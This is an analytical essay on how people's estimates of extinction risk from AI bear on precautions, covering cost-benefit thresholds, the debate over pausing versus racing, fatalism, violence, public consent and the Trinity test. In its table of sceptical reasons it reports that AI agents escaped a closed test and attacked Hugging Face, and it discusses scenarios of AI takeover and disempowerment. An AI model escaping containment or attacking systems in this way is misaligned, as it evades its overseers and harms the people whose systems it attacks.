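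A private citizen is more likely to be deciding whether to spend an hour reading about the risk. If her hour is worth 30 dollars and she puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, the hour is worth spending if it removes one part in about 270 billion of the risk. She can't tell whether her reading will have even this tiny effect, and she could spend the same hour on preventing pandemics or helping at a food bank. The calculation gives her a reason to think about AI long enough to form a view, but it doesn't show that AI should come before everything else.

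### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities of vast losses matter, anyone with a frightening enough story might seem able to demand anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You hardly believe him, but however small a chance you give him of keeping his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Almost everyone agrees you should keep the wallet.

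Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a similar objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They compare the concern about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction would outrank every other problem however unlikely it was. They ask why anyone who accepts such reasoning wouldn't bomb data centres.

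The action threshold avoids this problem as long as L counts only people alive now, because L is then large but finite. For someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion, the inspections would be worth 80 dollars.

The objection succeeds against arguments that count everyone who might ever live, because L then becomes so large that almost any precaution is justified at almost any expense. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley accept this. They write that the appeal to future generations "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. They still want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, already justifies the increase.

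Some stories about disaster deserve no weight. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows how this could happen, so keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. With AI, people have at least described how a catastrophe might happen.

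Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is true of the researchers' median answers, but it doesn't address someone who thinks the probability is one in a billion. The more relevant question for that person is whether anybody can justify a number that low.

### How low an estimate can reasonably be

Suppose Omar has an argument that puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability if his argument is sound. The overall probability is

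P(extinction) = P(extinction | sound) × P(sound) + P(extinction | flawed) × P(flawed).

If Omar allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is, his estimate of the risk rises to just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times his original figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that his argument is flawed.

Careful people make mistakes even when the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues cite studies suggesting that hospitals get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. They also describe an American particle accelerator that ran for five years with a flawed safety case. The safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence that dangerous collisions don't happen in nature, but if one had destroyed the Earth, nobody would have been around to observe it. The corrected calculation still found the risk to be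 tiny. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15.

Omar's argument is about future technology and politics, where mistakes are probably more common than in physics. If he allows a 1 in 50 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction if it is, his estimate rises to about 1 in 5,000, which is above the threshold for the inspections. But the 1 in 100 is only a guess, and Omar could reply that other things would prevent extinction even if his argument failed. Ord and colleagues agree that a second, independent argument would reduce the problem. Their reasoning makes one in a billion very hard to defend with a single argument, though it doesn't settle which number Omar should choose.

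### Unreliable probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no estimate of existential risk from AI is good enough to guide governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify one. The first is to extrapolate from past events, as car insurers do with accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a reliable model of how AI and governments will develop. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 per cent.

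Even a forecaster with an excellent record could greatly exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident which of them was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and can't do so with a number that nobody can explain.

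Much of this is right, but it isn't a reason to ignore the risk. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can be confident that it is below 1 in 8,000. Doing nothing is also a choice, as Price points out, and people have to make it with whatever evidence they have. Comparing a risk with a threshold doesn't require an exact figure, and Shulman and Thornley note that it often suffices for the risk to "exceed some low value". In the tournament, 0.25 per cent was near the bottom of the AI experts' range and is still 20 times the threshold for the inspections, though a quarter of the skilled forecasters gave answers close to zero.

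The objection is much stronger against expensive precautions. If a ban cost 10 trillion dollars and removed half the risk, its threshold would be 0.25 per cent. Many people in the tournament would have put the risk above that figure, and many others below it. A government that imposed the ban would be relying on the sort of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

Price and his critics disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price thinks it falls on people who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it could do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think it falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Both have a point, since a larger L lowers the threshold and a larger C raises it.

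Narayanan and Kapoor are less careful about their own preferred policy. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which would make r negative. That may be true, but it is an estimate about the same unprecedented event, and it is no easier for others to verify than the estimates they reject.

### The victims of precautions

Precautions can cause deaths by delaying something that would have prevented them. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, now emphasises this danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

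In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they have 1,400, because their yearly risk of dying stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. When the initial risk is low, he finds it best to launch as soon as possible, unless safety is improving exceptionally fast.

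C should include the lives lost because of a precaution. At 1 million dollars a life, a year's delay would cost about 62 trillion dollars if superintelligence would have prevented every death that year. Even a year's pause that removed the entire risk would then be worthwhile only to someone who put the risk above about 0.8 per cent. On these assumptions, a person whose estimate is 0.1 per cent should oppose the pause.

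These assumptions are very generous to superintelligence. It would take time to test even brilliant cures and get them to patients, and many deaths are not caused by disease. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that it examines one part of a more complex moral view.

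Many sceptics can't use the argument that a pause would cause many deaths by delaying medical progress. If their estimate is low because they think superintelligence is impossible or very far away, they shouldn't expect a pause to have that effect. The argument is strongest for someone who expects superintelligence to arrive soon, be safe and be extremely good at medicine. It gives little reason to oppose precautions that don't delay medical progress, such as protecting whistleblowers.

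How much risk is worth accepting also depends on how much people value extra income. Jones (2025), in slides from November of that year, asks how large a risk of AI killing everyone people should accept in return for much faster growth. Under one standard assumption about how much extra income improves people's lives, they should accept a risk of 33 per cent. If extra income quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer, the figure falls to 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, they should accept about 25 per cent even under this second assumption.

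### Too speculative to plan for

Richards and colleagues argue that planning for a rogue superintelligence is impractical because the unknowns multiply as people look further ahead. They note that society spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because they are unlikely and other problems are more pressing. They also make a version of the distraction argument.

A person with a very low estimate of the risk from AI could still want somebody to monitor it, as governments do with asteroids. According to Ord and colleagues, governments spend large sums on assessing the risk of large impacts, although experts put the annual probability at about one in a billion. Asteroids get this attention without being a leading political issue.

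Richards and colleagues suggest something similar themselves. They describe "checkpoints" that would show the danger becoming realistic, such as the full automation of mining, power stations and chip factories, or governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. This is a sensible way to deal with a speculative risk, but it works only if somebody is watching for the checkpoints and has the power to act, which takes planning.

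Checkpoints also work better if progress is slow. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, suggests that gradual progress would let people see the danger by looking at existing systems. If progress suddenly sped up, one laboratory could pull years ahead of the others, and the danger might come soon after a warning sign.

### What sceptics contribute

Sceptics improve a discussion when they give reasons that other people can check. Richards and colleagues argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. They add that robots are improving more slowly than software. A non-specialist can follow both points and watch whether they remain true. She can also see that dependence protects people better against extinction than against disempowerment, since a superintelligence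 that needs people alive could still control them.

Sceptics also notice drawbacks of proposed safety measures that worried people overlook. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a voluntary pause becomes more tempting to break as more companies join it, much as doping gives an athlete a bigger advantage when competitors are clean. Richards and colleagues warn that restricting the open release of AI models could make the industry less transparent and help monopolies. Anyone proposing these measures needs to address such effects, because they increase C and could make r negative.

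Some sceptics support precautions for other reasons. The forum post recommends that companies test their models for dangerous behaviour before release and set up a professional body like the American Bar Association. Richards and colleagues want to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and they support research into detecting manipulative AI. The other benefits of such measures lower the action threshold. If the 10 billion dollars of inspections also prevented 9 billion dollars of fraud, the reduction in extinction risk would have to justify only the remaining 1 billion, and the threshold would fall to 1 in 80,000. If they prevented more than 10 billion dollars' worth, they would be worth having even if AI posed no risk of extinction. People who disagree about P(doom) by a factor of a thousand could therefore support the same inspections.

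### Reasoned estimates and refusals

Asking people what would change their minds is a good way to tell a reasoned low estimate from a refusal to consider the question. Richards and colleagues can answer, because they have described their checkpoints. *Nature*'s editorial is closer to a refusal. Price complains that it dismissed a group of leading scientists and questioned their motives without assembling comparable expertise on the other side.

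Speculating about why people believe something is another way of avoiding their arguments. The forum poster suggested that worried experts were fooling themselves, but agreed in the comments that "armchair psychoanalysis" wasn't useful.

A reasoned estimate can still be very low. Someone can reasonably turn to other things once she has considered the argument, allowed for her own mistakes and decided what would change her mind. Price's principle gives her a reason to look again when the evidence changes, but not to be anxious or to join a campaign. Some of the evidence has changed since sceptics gave their reasons.

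| Sceptical reason | What has happened since | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It is only an assumption that AI will act as an agent and escape control (*Red teaming existential risk from AI*) | OpenAI's agents left a closed test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Not for brief escapes, but still for a permanent one |
| Most AI researchers see extinction from AI as a remote prospect (Richards and colleagues) | The median researcher surveyed in December 2024 put extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% | Doubtful, though the response rate was low |
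| People will know in advance when the danger becomes credible (Richards and colleagues) | The attack was a public warning, but it came after the agents had broken in | Partly |
| AI can't maintain itself without people (Richards and colleagues) | The attack involved no factories or power stations | Yes, as far as the attack shows |

A sceptic should raise her estimate only if she based it on a reason that has weakened. Suppose she put the risk at 0.1 per cent partly because she gave misalignment a 10 per cent chance, and after the attack she thinks 50 per cent is more realistic. If nothing else in her reasoning changes, her estimate rises to 0.5 per cent, which is still very low but is 40 times the threshold for the inspections. If she relied instead on AI's need for people to run mines and chip factories, the attack gives her little reason to change her estimate.

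## What follows from a very high estimate

People who think an AI catastrophe is very likely don't necessarily have a strong reason to act. What matters is how much a precaution would reduce the risk, and a person can believe both that the risk is enormous and that nothing will reduce it. The safety benefit of a measure is

P(catastrophe without the measure) − P(catastrophe with it).

Suppose four people are deciding whether to campaign for an international treaty on AI.

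| What they think the treaty would do | Risk without it | Risk with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Help very slightly | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Halve the risk | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Halve the risk | 95% | 47.5% | 47.5 points |

The person in the top row is almost certain of disaster and has no reason to campaign. The two people who expect campaigning to make a one-point difference have equally good reasons to do it, although one's estimate of the risk is nearly 50 times the other's. If the catastrophe is extinction, one point amounts to 80 million lives on average. The person in the bottom row has by far the best reason, because halving a large risk achieves more than halving a small one.

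### Fatalism

Some of the most pessimistic campaigners don't claim that catastrophe is unavoidable. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a Washington state public affairs programme, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), that things would go catastrophically wrong "if humanity builds superintelligent AI with our current methods". On this view, humanity could avoid catastrophe by not building it or by finding better methods. Someone could agree with Scher completely and still expect humanity to survive, if they think governments will step in.

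Fatalism sometimes rests on a mistake that Cicero discussed in *On Fate*. A sick man reasons that he will either recover or not, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the man's recovery may depend on his calling one. A P(doom) of 95 per cent likewise includes a guess about what people will do. If it assumes that governments will do nothing, they can't use it as a reason not to act.

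A better argument for fatalism is that competition will defeat every remedy. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that slowing down would be safer. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Competitive pressure is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it is a much weaker objection to a law that binds every company, because obeying such a law doesn't put a company behind the others.

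Many people also feel that nothing they do could affect the risk. On the assumptions used earlier, someone who puts the risk at 95 per cent has reason to spend an hour worth 30 dollars if doing so removes about one 250-trillionth of that risk. Nobody can show that a letter to a senator has that much effect, but it would be just as hard to show that it has less.

### Different routes to 90 per cent

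Two people who both put the risk at 90 per cent can want different remedies because they expect different things to go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes several routes to such an estimate in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. The table lists the remedies that each belief seems to support.

| Why the estimate is high | What would probably help most |
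|---|---|
| Developers must hit a very precise target at the first attempt, as Yudkowsky argues | Not building superintelligence until somebody knows how |
| Existing methods might work, but companies would apply them badly | More time, outside evaluators and better-run companies |
| Even if AI does what its developers intend, their plans for using it would end in disaster | Public agreement on what such systems are for |

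A careful person can also reach a very high number from these beliefs. Suppose that survival requires methods that work, companies that apply them properly and a sensible plan for using the result. If each has a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent, and the risk is 87.5 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the risk is about 49 per cent.

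A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster gets a low estimate of the risk, and a pessimist who multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to safety gets a high one. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what happens when one step fails. The pessimist assumes that a single failure is fatal, but people might notice a badly trained system and repair it, as they do with most faulty technology. The sceptic assumes that disaster requires one particular chain of events, when there may be several.

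### Whether careful developers should stop or stay ahead

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued publicly about what its developers should do. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described a choice between convincing developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities and ensuring that the most responsible ones are in the lead. A 2025 post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, had already divided the field into people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who don't want to race.

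The blogger Scott Alexander defends staying ahead. He opposes a strategy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). As he defines it, SURA requires careful companies to stop, their employees to quit, and careful countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not their rivals do the same. He would prefer a pause that all governments agree on, which he calls Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a detailed version, built around joint regulation with China.

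Alexander doubts that governments will agree in time, so he wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C. Companies that take misalignment seriously would build as long a lead as possible, use it to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. They couldn't do this if they had already stopped developing AI, or if their most worried researchers had left.

Many people inside the companies reason similarly. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that safety-minded developers often say that progress is inevitable and that they are the people best suited to build AI safely. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic researcher Sam Marks wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that researchers still have no reliable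 way to align these systems.

On the other side, Zvi argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else would do it" isn't one. He still wants a fallback, and says few people support SURA in the extreme form Alexander describes. David Krueger told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that he wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium". This would bind every country, so it is closer to Alexander's first choice than to a unilateral halt.

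The size of a person's estimate affects which side looks right. P(doom) can be split into two parts:

P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(catastrophe if they do).

Suppose a careful company stops and the publicity prompts governments to act, reducing the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 90 to 80 per cent. But if someone still builds it, the builder will probably be less careful. Priya thinks careful developers have a good chance of success, while Jonas thinks they would almost certainly fail.

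| | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, if the company continues | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Priya, if it stops | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Jonas, if the company continues | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Jonas, if it stops | 80% | 98% | 78.4% |

Priya should want the company to continue and Jonas should want it to stop. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe above 89 per cent if the company continues and somebody builds superintelligence. On these invented figures, that person should want the company to stop however reckless its rivals are, because even the most reckless rivals can't raise the chance above 100 per cent.

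Alexander's position fits this pattern. His overall estimate is 25 per cent, which is not very high in the sense used here, and he thinks a really good version of Plan C would work about 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

The example also assumes that stopping makes governments more likely to act. If it doesn't, stopping has no benefit to offset the loss of a careful developer. Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best recent test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited it with propelling AI risk "into the public eye". But the attack on Hugging Face had come to light less than two months earlier, so nobody can say how much of the attention was due to him. A company also loses much less expertise when one person resigns than it would if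 every worried employee left. The first few resignations probably bring most of the publicity and do the least harm to Plan C.

Alexander and his critics also argue by analogy. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or its soldiers to desert. Pace prefers the analogy of a safety company that sees a rival building a doomsday device and starts building one too, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding.

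The analogies to Ukraine's army and to a doomsday device each assume an answer to the main question, which is whether superintelligence would be much safer if careful people built it. Ukraine's army can protect people by fighting, while a doomsday device kills everyone no matter who builds it. Alexander's comparison with nuclear weapons is closer, since they are dangerous no matter who has them. But a country can deter its enemies with a bomb it never uses, while a company that builds a misaligned superintelligence may already have caused the catastrophe.

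Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and Plan C fails this test because every company can think of itself as the responsible one. Elon Musk, for example, warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and he now says people can trust his own company to develop superintelligence, according to New Humanist. Buterin's objection is a strong argument against letting companies decide for themselves who is responsible, but it would be weaker if independent evaluators decided.

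Most non-specialists don't work at an AI company, so they can act without settling this dispute over whether to resign from one. Both sides would prefer a pause that binds everyone, and a voter can support that without deciding what an Anthropic employee should do if it fails.

### Distress and despair

A broadcaster choosing guests, or a committee choosing witnesses, might want to exclude people with very high estimates for fear of spreading despair. Hardly any research has examined distress or fatalism among people who hold such estimates, so the evidence is mostly personal testimony. A writer for PauseAI describes feeling stressed and anxious, partly from fear of the end of the world and partly from the pressure to do something about it. The writer says this stress can motivate or paralyse people, and compares the hopelessness to that of a cancer diagnosis.

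PauseAI says that people can write letters, protest or donate, and that these actions have "a real impact". It has an obvious interest in saying so. Readers who try these actions and see no result may feel worse.

People can also be afraid and hopeful at once. Zvi writes in *The Curve Bends You* that people at the October 2026 conference were in good spirits although "everyone is terrified". They were hopeful because company employees were speaking up and politicians were paying attention. A year earlier, the situation had seemed grim to him. This is one man's impression of an unusual crowd, but it suggests that despair depends less on how large people think the risk is than on whether they think anyone can reduce it. A speaker who gives a very high estimate should therefore explain what would lower it. If nothing would, listeners can reasonably prefer to spend their time with their families.

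### Failed predictions

If a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen by the forecast date, everyone who warned of it may lose credibility. But how much trust each forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose you think a pessimist and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, your trust in the pessimist should change as follows.

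| Pessimist's estimate for 2030 | Chance that she was right, after 2030 passes safely |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% |

Someone who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 95 per cent risks nearly all her credibility, whereas an estimate of 10 per cent would risk almost none. She could protect herself by naming no date, as Scher did, but then her critics would get little credit for each safe year, and her listeners would learn little from it.

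The public may not be this careful. Journalists could lump the 10 per cent forecaster together with the 95 per cent one, and a failed prediction by either might make people ignore a later, better-founded warning. This risk is a reason for pessimists to state their probabilities clearly and for others in the field to disagree with them in public. It isn't much of a reason to exclude pessimists, since sceptics make failed predictions too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of having doubted since 2019 that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. The letter is openly hostile, so it is a poor guide to what Pinker meant, but readers can check the accusation against what he wrote.

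### Certainty and drastic measures

Vitalik writes that anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy". Researchers disagree widely, so an estimate of 95 per cent needs unusually good support. Pessimists also sometimes overstate the evidence. Scher told TVW that the median view among surveyed researchers was about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all", but that figure also covers permanent disempowerment, so the figure for extinction alone is probably lower.

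The same standard applies to people who are certain that AI is safe. Overconfidence is a reason to trust a speaker's estimate less, but her arguments may still be good. Overconfidence matters most when she proposes something that would be hard to undo.

New Humanist warns that preventing extinction can become a "sacred value", a commitment that people refuse to weigh against its costs. They might then dismiss judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries. The magazine cites a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced AI, but also warned that such a system could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Yann LeCun considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

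Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks such worries get too much attention. Her *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) argues that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, and that people who had stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget such a valuable technology forever. She is probably right that they could restart research. But a government that has gained new surveillance powers may be reluctant to give them up. Laws that expire unless a legislature renews them would address much of this problem. People with very high estimates could accept such laws, since they should expect the evidence for renewal to be strong.

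### Harassment and violence

Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone might try to stop them by force. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that violence can appeal to a radicalised person partly because most people have no other way to change the course of AI.

A very high estimate of the risk doesn't justify violence, even for someone who considers only the consequences. An attack on one executive wouldn't stop the other companies' work and would discredit the people campaigning for a treaty, so it would be more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it. PauseAI condemns "all forms of violence", according to Transformer. Beliefs about extinction are also a very poor guide to who is dangerous. Tens of millions of Americans think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and almost none of them will ever attack anyone.

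Even so, it is safer for speakers to criticise a company's decisions than to portray its staff as murderers. In the British trial described earlier, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which gives campaigners a reason to provoke it. Zvi calls building AI that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever the consequences. He is arguing for resignations and a pause, but an angry reader may remember only the word "evil".

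Yudkowsky has suggested that the United States should consider airstrikes on rogue data centres if international regulation fails, according to New Humanist. Habryka thinks a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Taking that risk could be reasonable if catastrophe is nearly certain otherwise, but if the true risk is 1 per cent, using force could start a war between nuclear powers to prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened. Proposals to use force therefore need much stronger evidence than a request for inspections does.

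### What excluding pessimists would lose

Some pessimists describe what they expect in enough detail for others to check it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a rapid and badly controlled acceleration in AI research. Alexander, who co-wrote it, says in *Introducing Plan A* that it correctly predicted the rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026. He is judging his own work, and a correct prediction about coding agents doesn't show that the later, more frightening parts will come true. But readers can compare each part with events, which they can't do with a vague assurance that everything will be fine.

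Plan A, by the same team, describes year by year what they think the United States should do until 2040. Alexander hopes people will use it as a minimum standard and ask any politician with an AI policy whether they have a better idea of where that policy leads. Readers who put the risk at 1 per cent can use the plan this way too.

Leaving out the most worried experts would also distort the public's idea of expert opinion. Suppose ten experts give estimates of 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25, 70 and 90 per cent. Their mean is about 22 per cent, but it falls to about 7 per cent without the two highest. An audience that heard only the other eight would think that experts nearly agreed. Leaving out everyone at 1 per cent would mislead people in the other direction, although it would change the mean much less.

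## Whether people exposed to the risk have a right to a say

According to the argument from consent, people should have some influence over decisions about AI because they are exposed to the danger, whether or not their involvement improves the decisions. The reasons for taking part discussed so far depend instead on how large a person thinks the risk is and whether anyone can reduce it.

### The argument from consent

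1. If some people impose a grave risk on others, those others have a claim to influence the decision.
2. If AI development creates a risk of extinction, it imposes that risk on everyone.
3. How much risk is acceptable, and in return for what benefit, is a question of values that technical knowledge doesn't answer.
4. Therefore, specialists alone should not decide.

Everyday life seems full of exceptions to the first premise. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, though pedestrians can influence traffic laws and the risk to each of them is small. The premise's plausibility also depends on what counts as "grave". A café owner may lose her living when a rival opens nearby, yet few people think she should have a vote on it. The premise is much more plausible for risks to life, especially when people can't avoid them. Smokers can reduce their risk by quitting, but people couldn't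 escape an AI catastrophe by not using chatbots.

People can have a claim to be heard before anyone has proved that they are in danger. This answers sceptics who accept the second premise but say that there is no risk, so nobody needs to be consulted. Their reply seems to hand the decision back to specialists, who would judge whether the risk exists. But if half the engineers who inspect a dam expect it to burst, the farmers below it should have a say in what happens next, even if the dam later turns out to be sound. AI researchers disagree at least as much as these engineers, and their median estimate of the risk in the latest survey was 10 per cent.

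The conclusion is modest, since it leaves open how much influence the public should have and how people should exercise it. Even so, many proposals fall short of it. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary.

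### Questions of fact and questions of value

The organisation DemocracyNext gives a short version of the third premise in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*: experts can tell us what is possible, but finding out what is desirable takes public deliberation.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both think that launching a superintelligence today would save 10 million people who would otherwise die while researchers made it safer, but that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. They also think waiting would remove this danger. On average, launching today would then kill 8 million people and save about 10 million. Ruth counts every life equally, so she wants to launch. Daniel wants to wait because he thinks the end of humanity would be far worse than the same number of separate deaths. More research on AI wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they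 already agree about all the facts.

Specialists differ enormously on how much existential risk is acceptable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests reducing it to a negligible level, such as under 0.001 per cent per century. Jones's limits ranged from about 2 to 33 per cent, and Bostrom's simplest model allowed up to 97 per cent. Some of this gap comes from factual assumptions, such as how much longer people would live, but much of it from what each author chose to count.

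Facts and values are harder to separate in practice. A scientist who decides how much evidence she needs before calling a system safe is also deciding which mistake would be worse. People's preferences also often rest on factual beliefs. A voter who opposes AI because he thinks a chatbot is secretly controlling his bank has made a factual mistake, and nobody has to treat it as a value. So the third premise shows only that specialists' knowledge gives them no extra authority over how much danger other people should accept, and it doesn't justify ignoring them.

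### The Trinity test

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It is a hard case for the argument from consent because a few physicists assessed a possible danger to everyone on Earth without consulting anyone else, and their assessment was correct.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The bomb might make the air so hot that its nitrogen nuclei fused, and the energy from this might heat the surrounding air until the reaction spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain why it couldn't. The reaction can spread only if

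energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation.

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times more than a typical chemical reaction between two molecules. But electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely.

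Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In a 1946 report, a year after the test, Teller and two colleagues estimated it from the size of the nuclei. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, although the margin shrank at higher temperatures. Experiments in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than they had assumed.

Accounts differ on whether the physicists thought a catastrophe was improbable or impossible. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, discussed the danger with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Nautilus, Buck said Compton would proceed only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe told Horgan that it never occurred to him that the test would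 set the atmosphere on fire, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew this was impossible.

If they did know that, the test imposed no risk of extinction and there was nothing to consent to. But if Compton was prepared to accept a three-in-a-million chance of extinction, then with roughly 2.3 billion people alive, he was prepared to accept about 7,000 deaths on average. Physics can't determine whether the bomb justified that risk. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Many people would agree, but this is a judgement about values, and people living under Nazi occupation had at least as much right to make it as he did.

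Secrecy made public consultation almost impossible. People could hardly have weighed the danger without knowing what the test was for, and telling them would have revealed the atomic bomb project to the government's enemies. Officials could still have asked a few outsiders sworn to secrecy, such as judges, members of Congress and physicists who weren't working on the project. Such a group couldn't have consented on behalf of the world, but it could have asked Compton to justify his limit. In Germany, a version of the worry did reach Hitler, though telling one dictator is hardly consultation. Inside Science quotes an account in which he was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star.

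The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for what happened after the war, when the bomb's existence was public. Bethe discussed the question publicly in 1946, but the full calculation stayed secret until 1979. Meanwhile, the United States developed hydrogen bombs up to about a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb it had tested in New Mexico. According to Wiescher and Langanke, even the physicists who measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s weren't told directly why anyone wanted the data.

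The case for consulting the public is stronger with AI than it was in 1945. AI companies openly say that they want to build superintelligence, so whether they should could be debated publicly without revealing a secret. Nobody has a calculation for AI like the Trinity physicists' comparison of fusion with radiation, which showed that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The physicists deserve credit for getting the correct answer, but that doesn't show that they had the right to decide how much risk was acceptable.

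### Eight billion people and their governments

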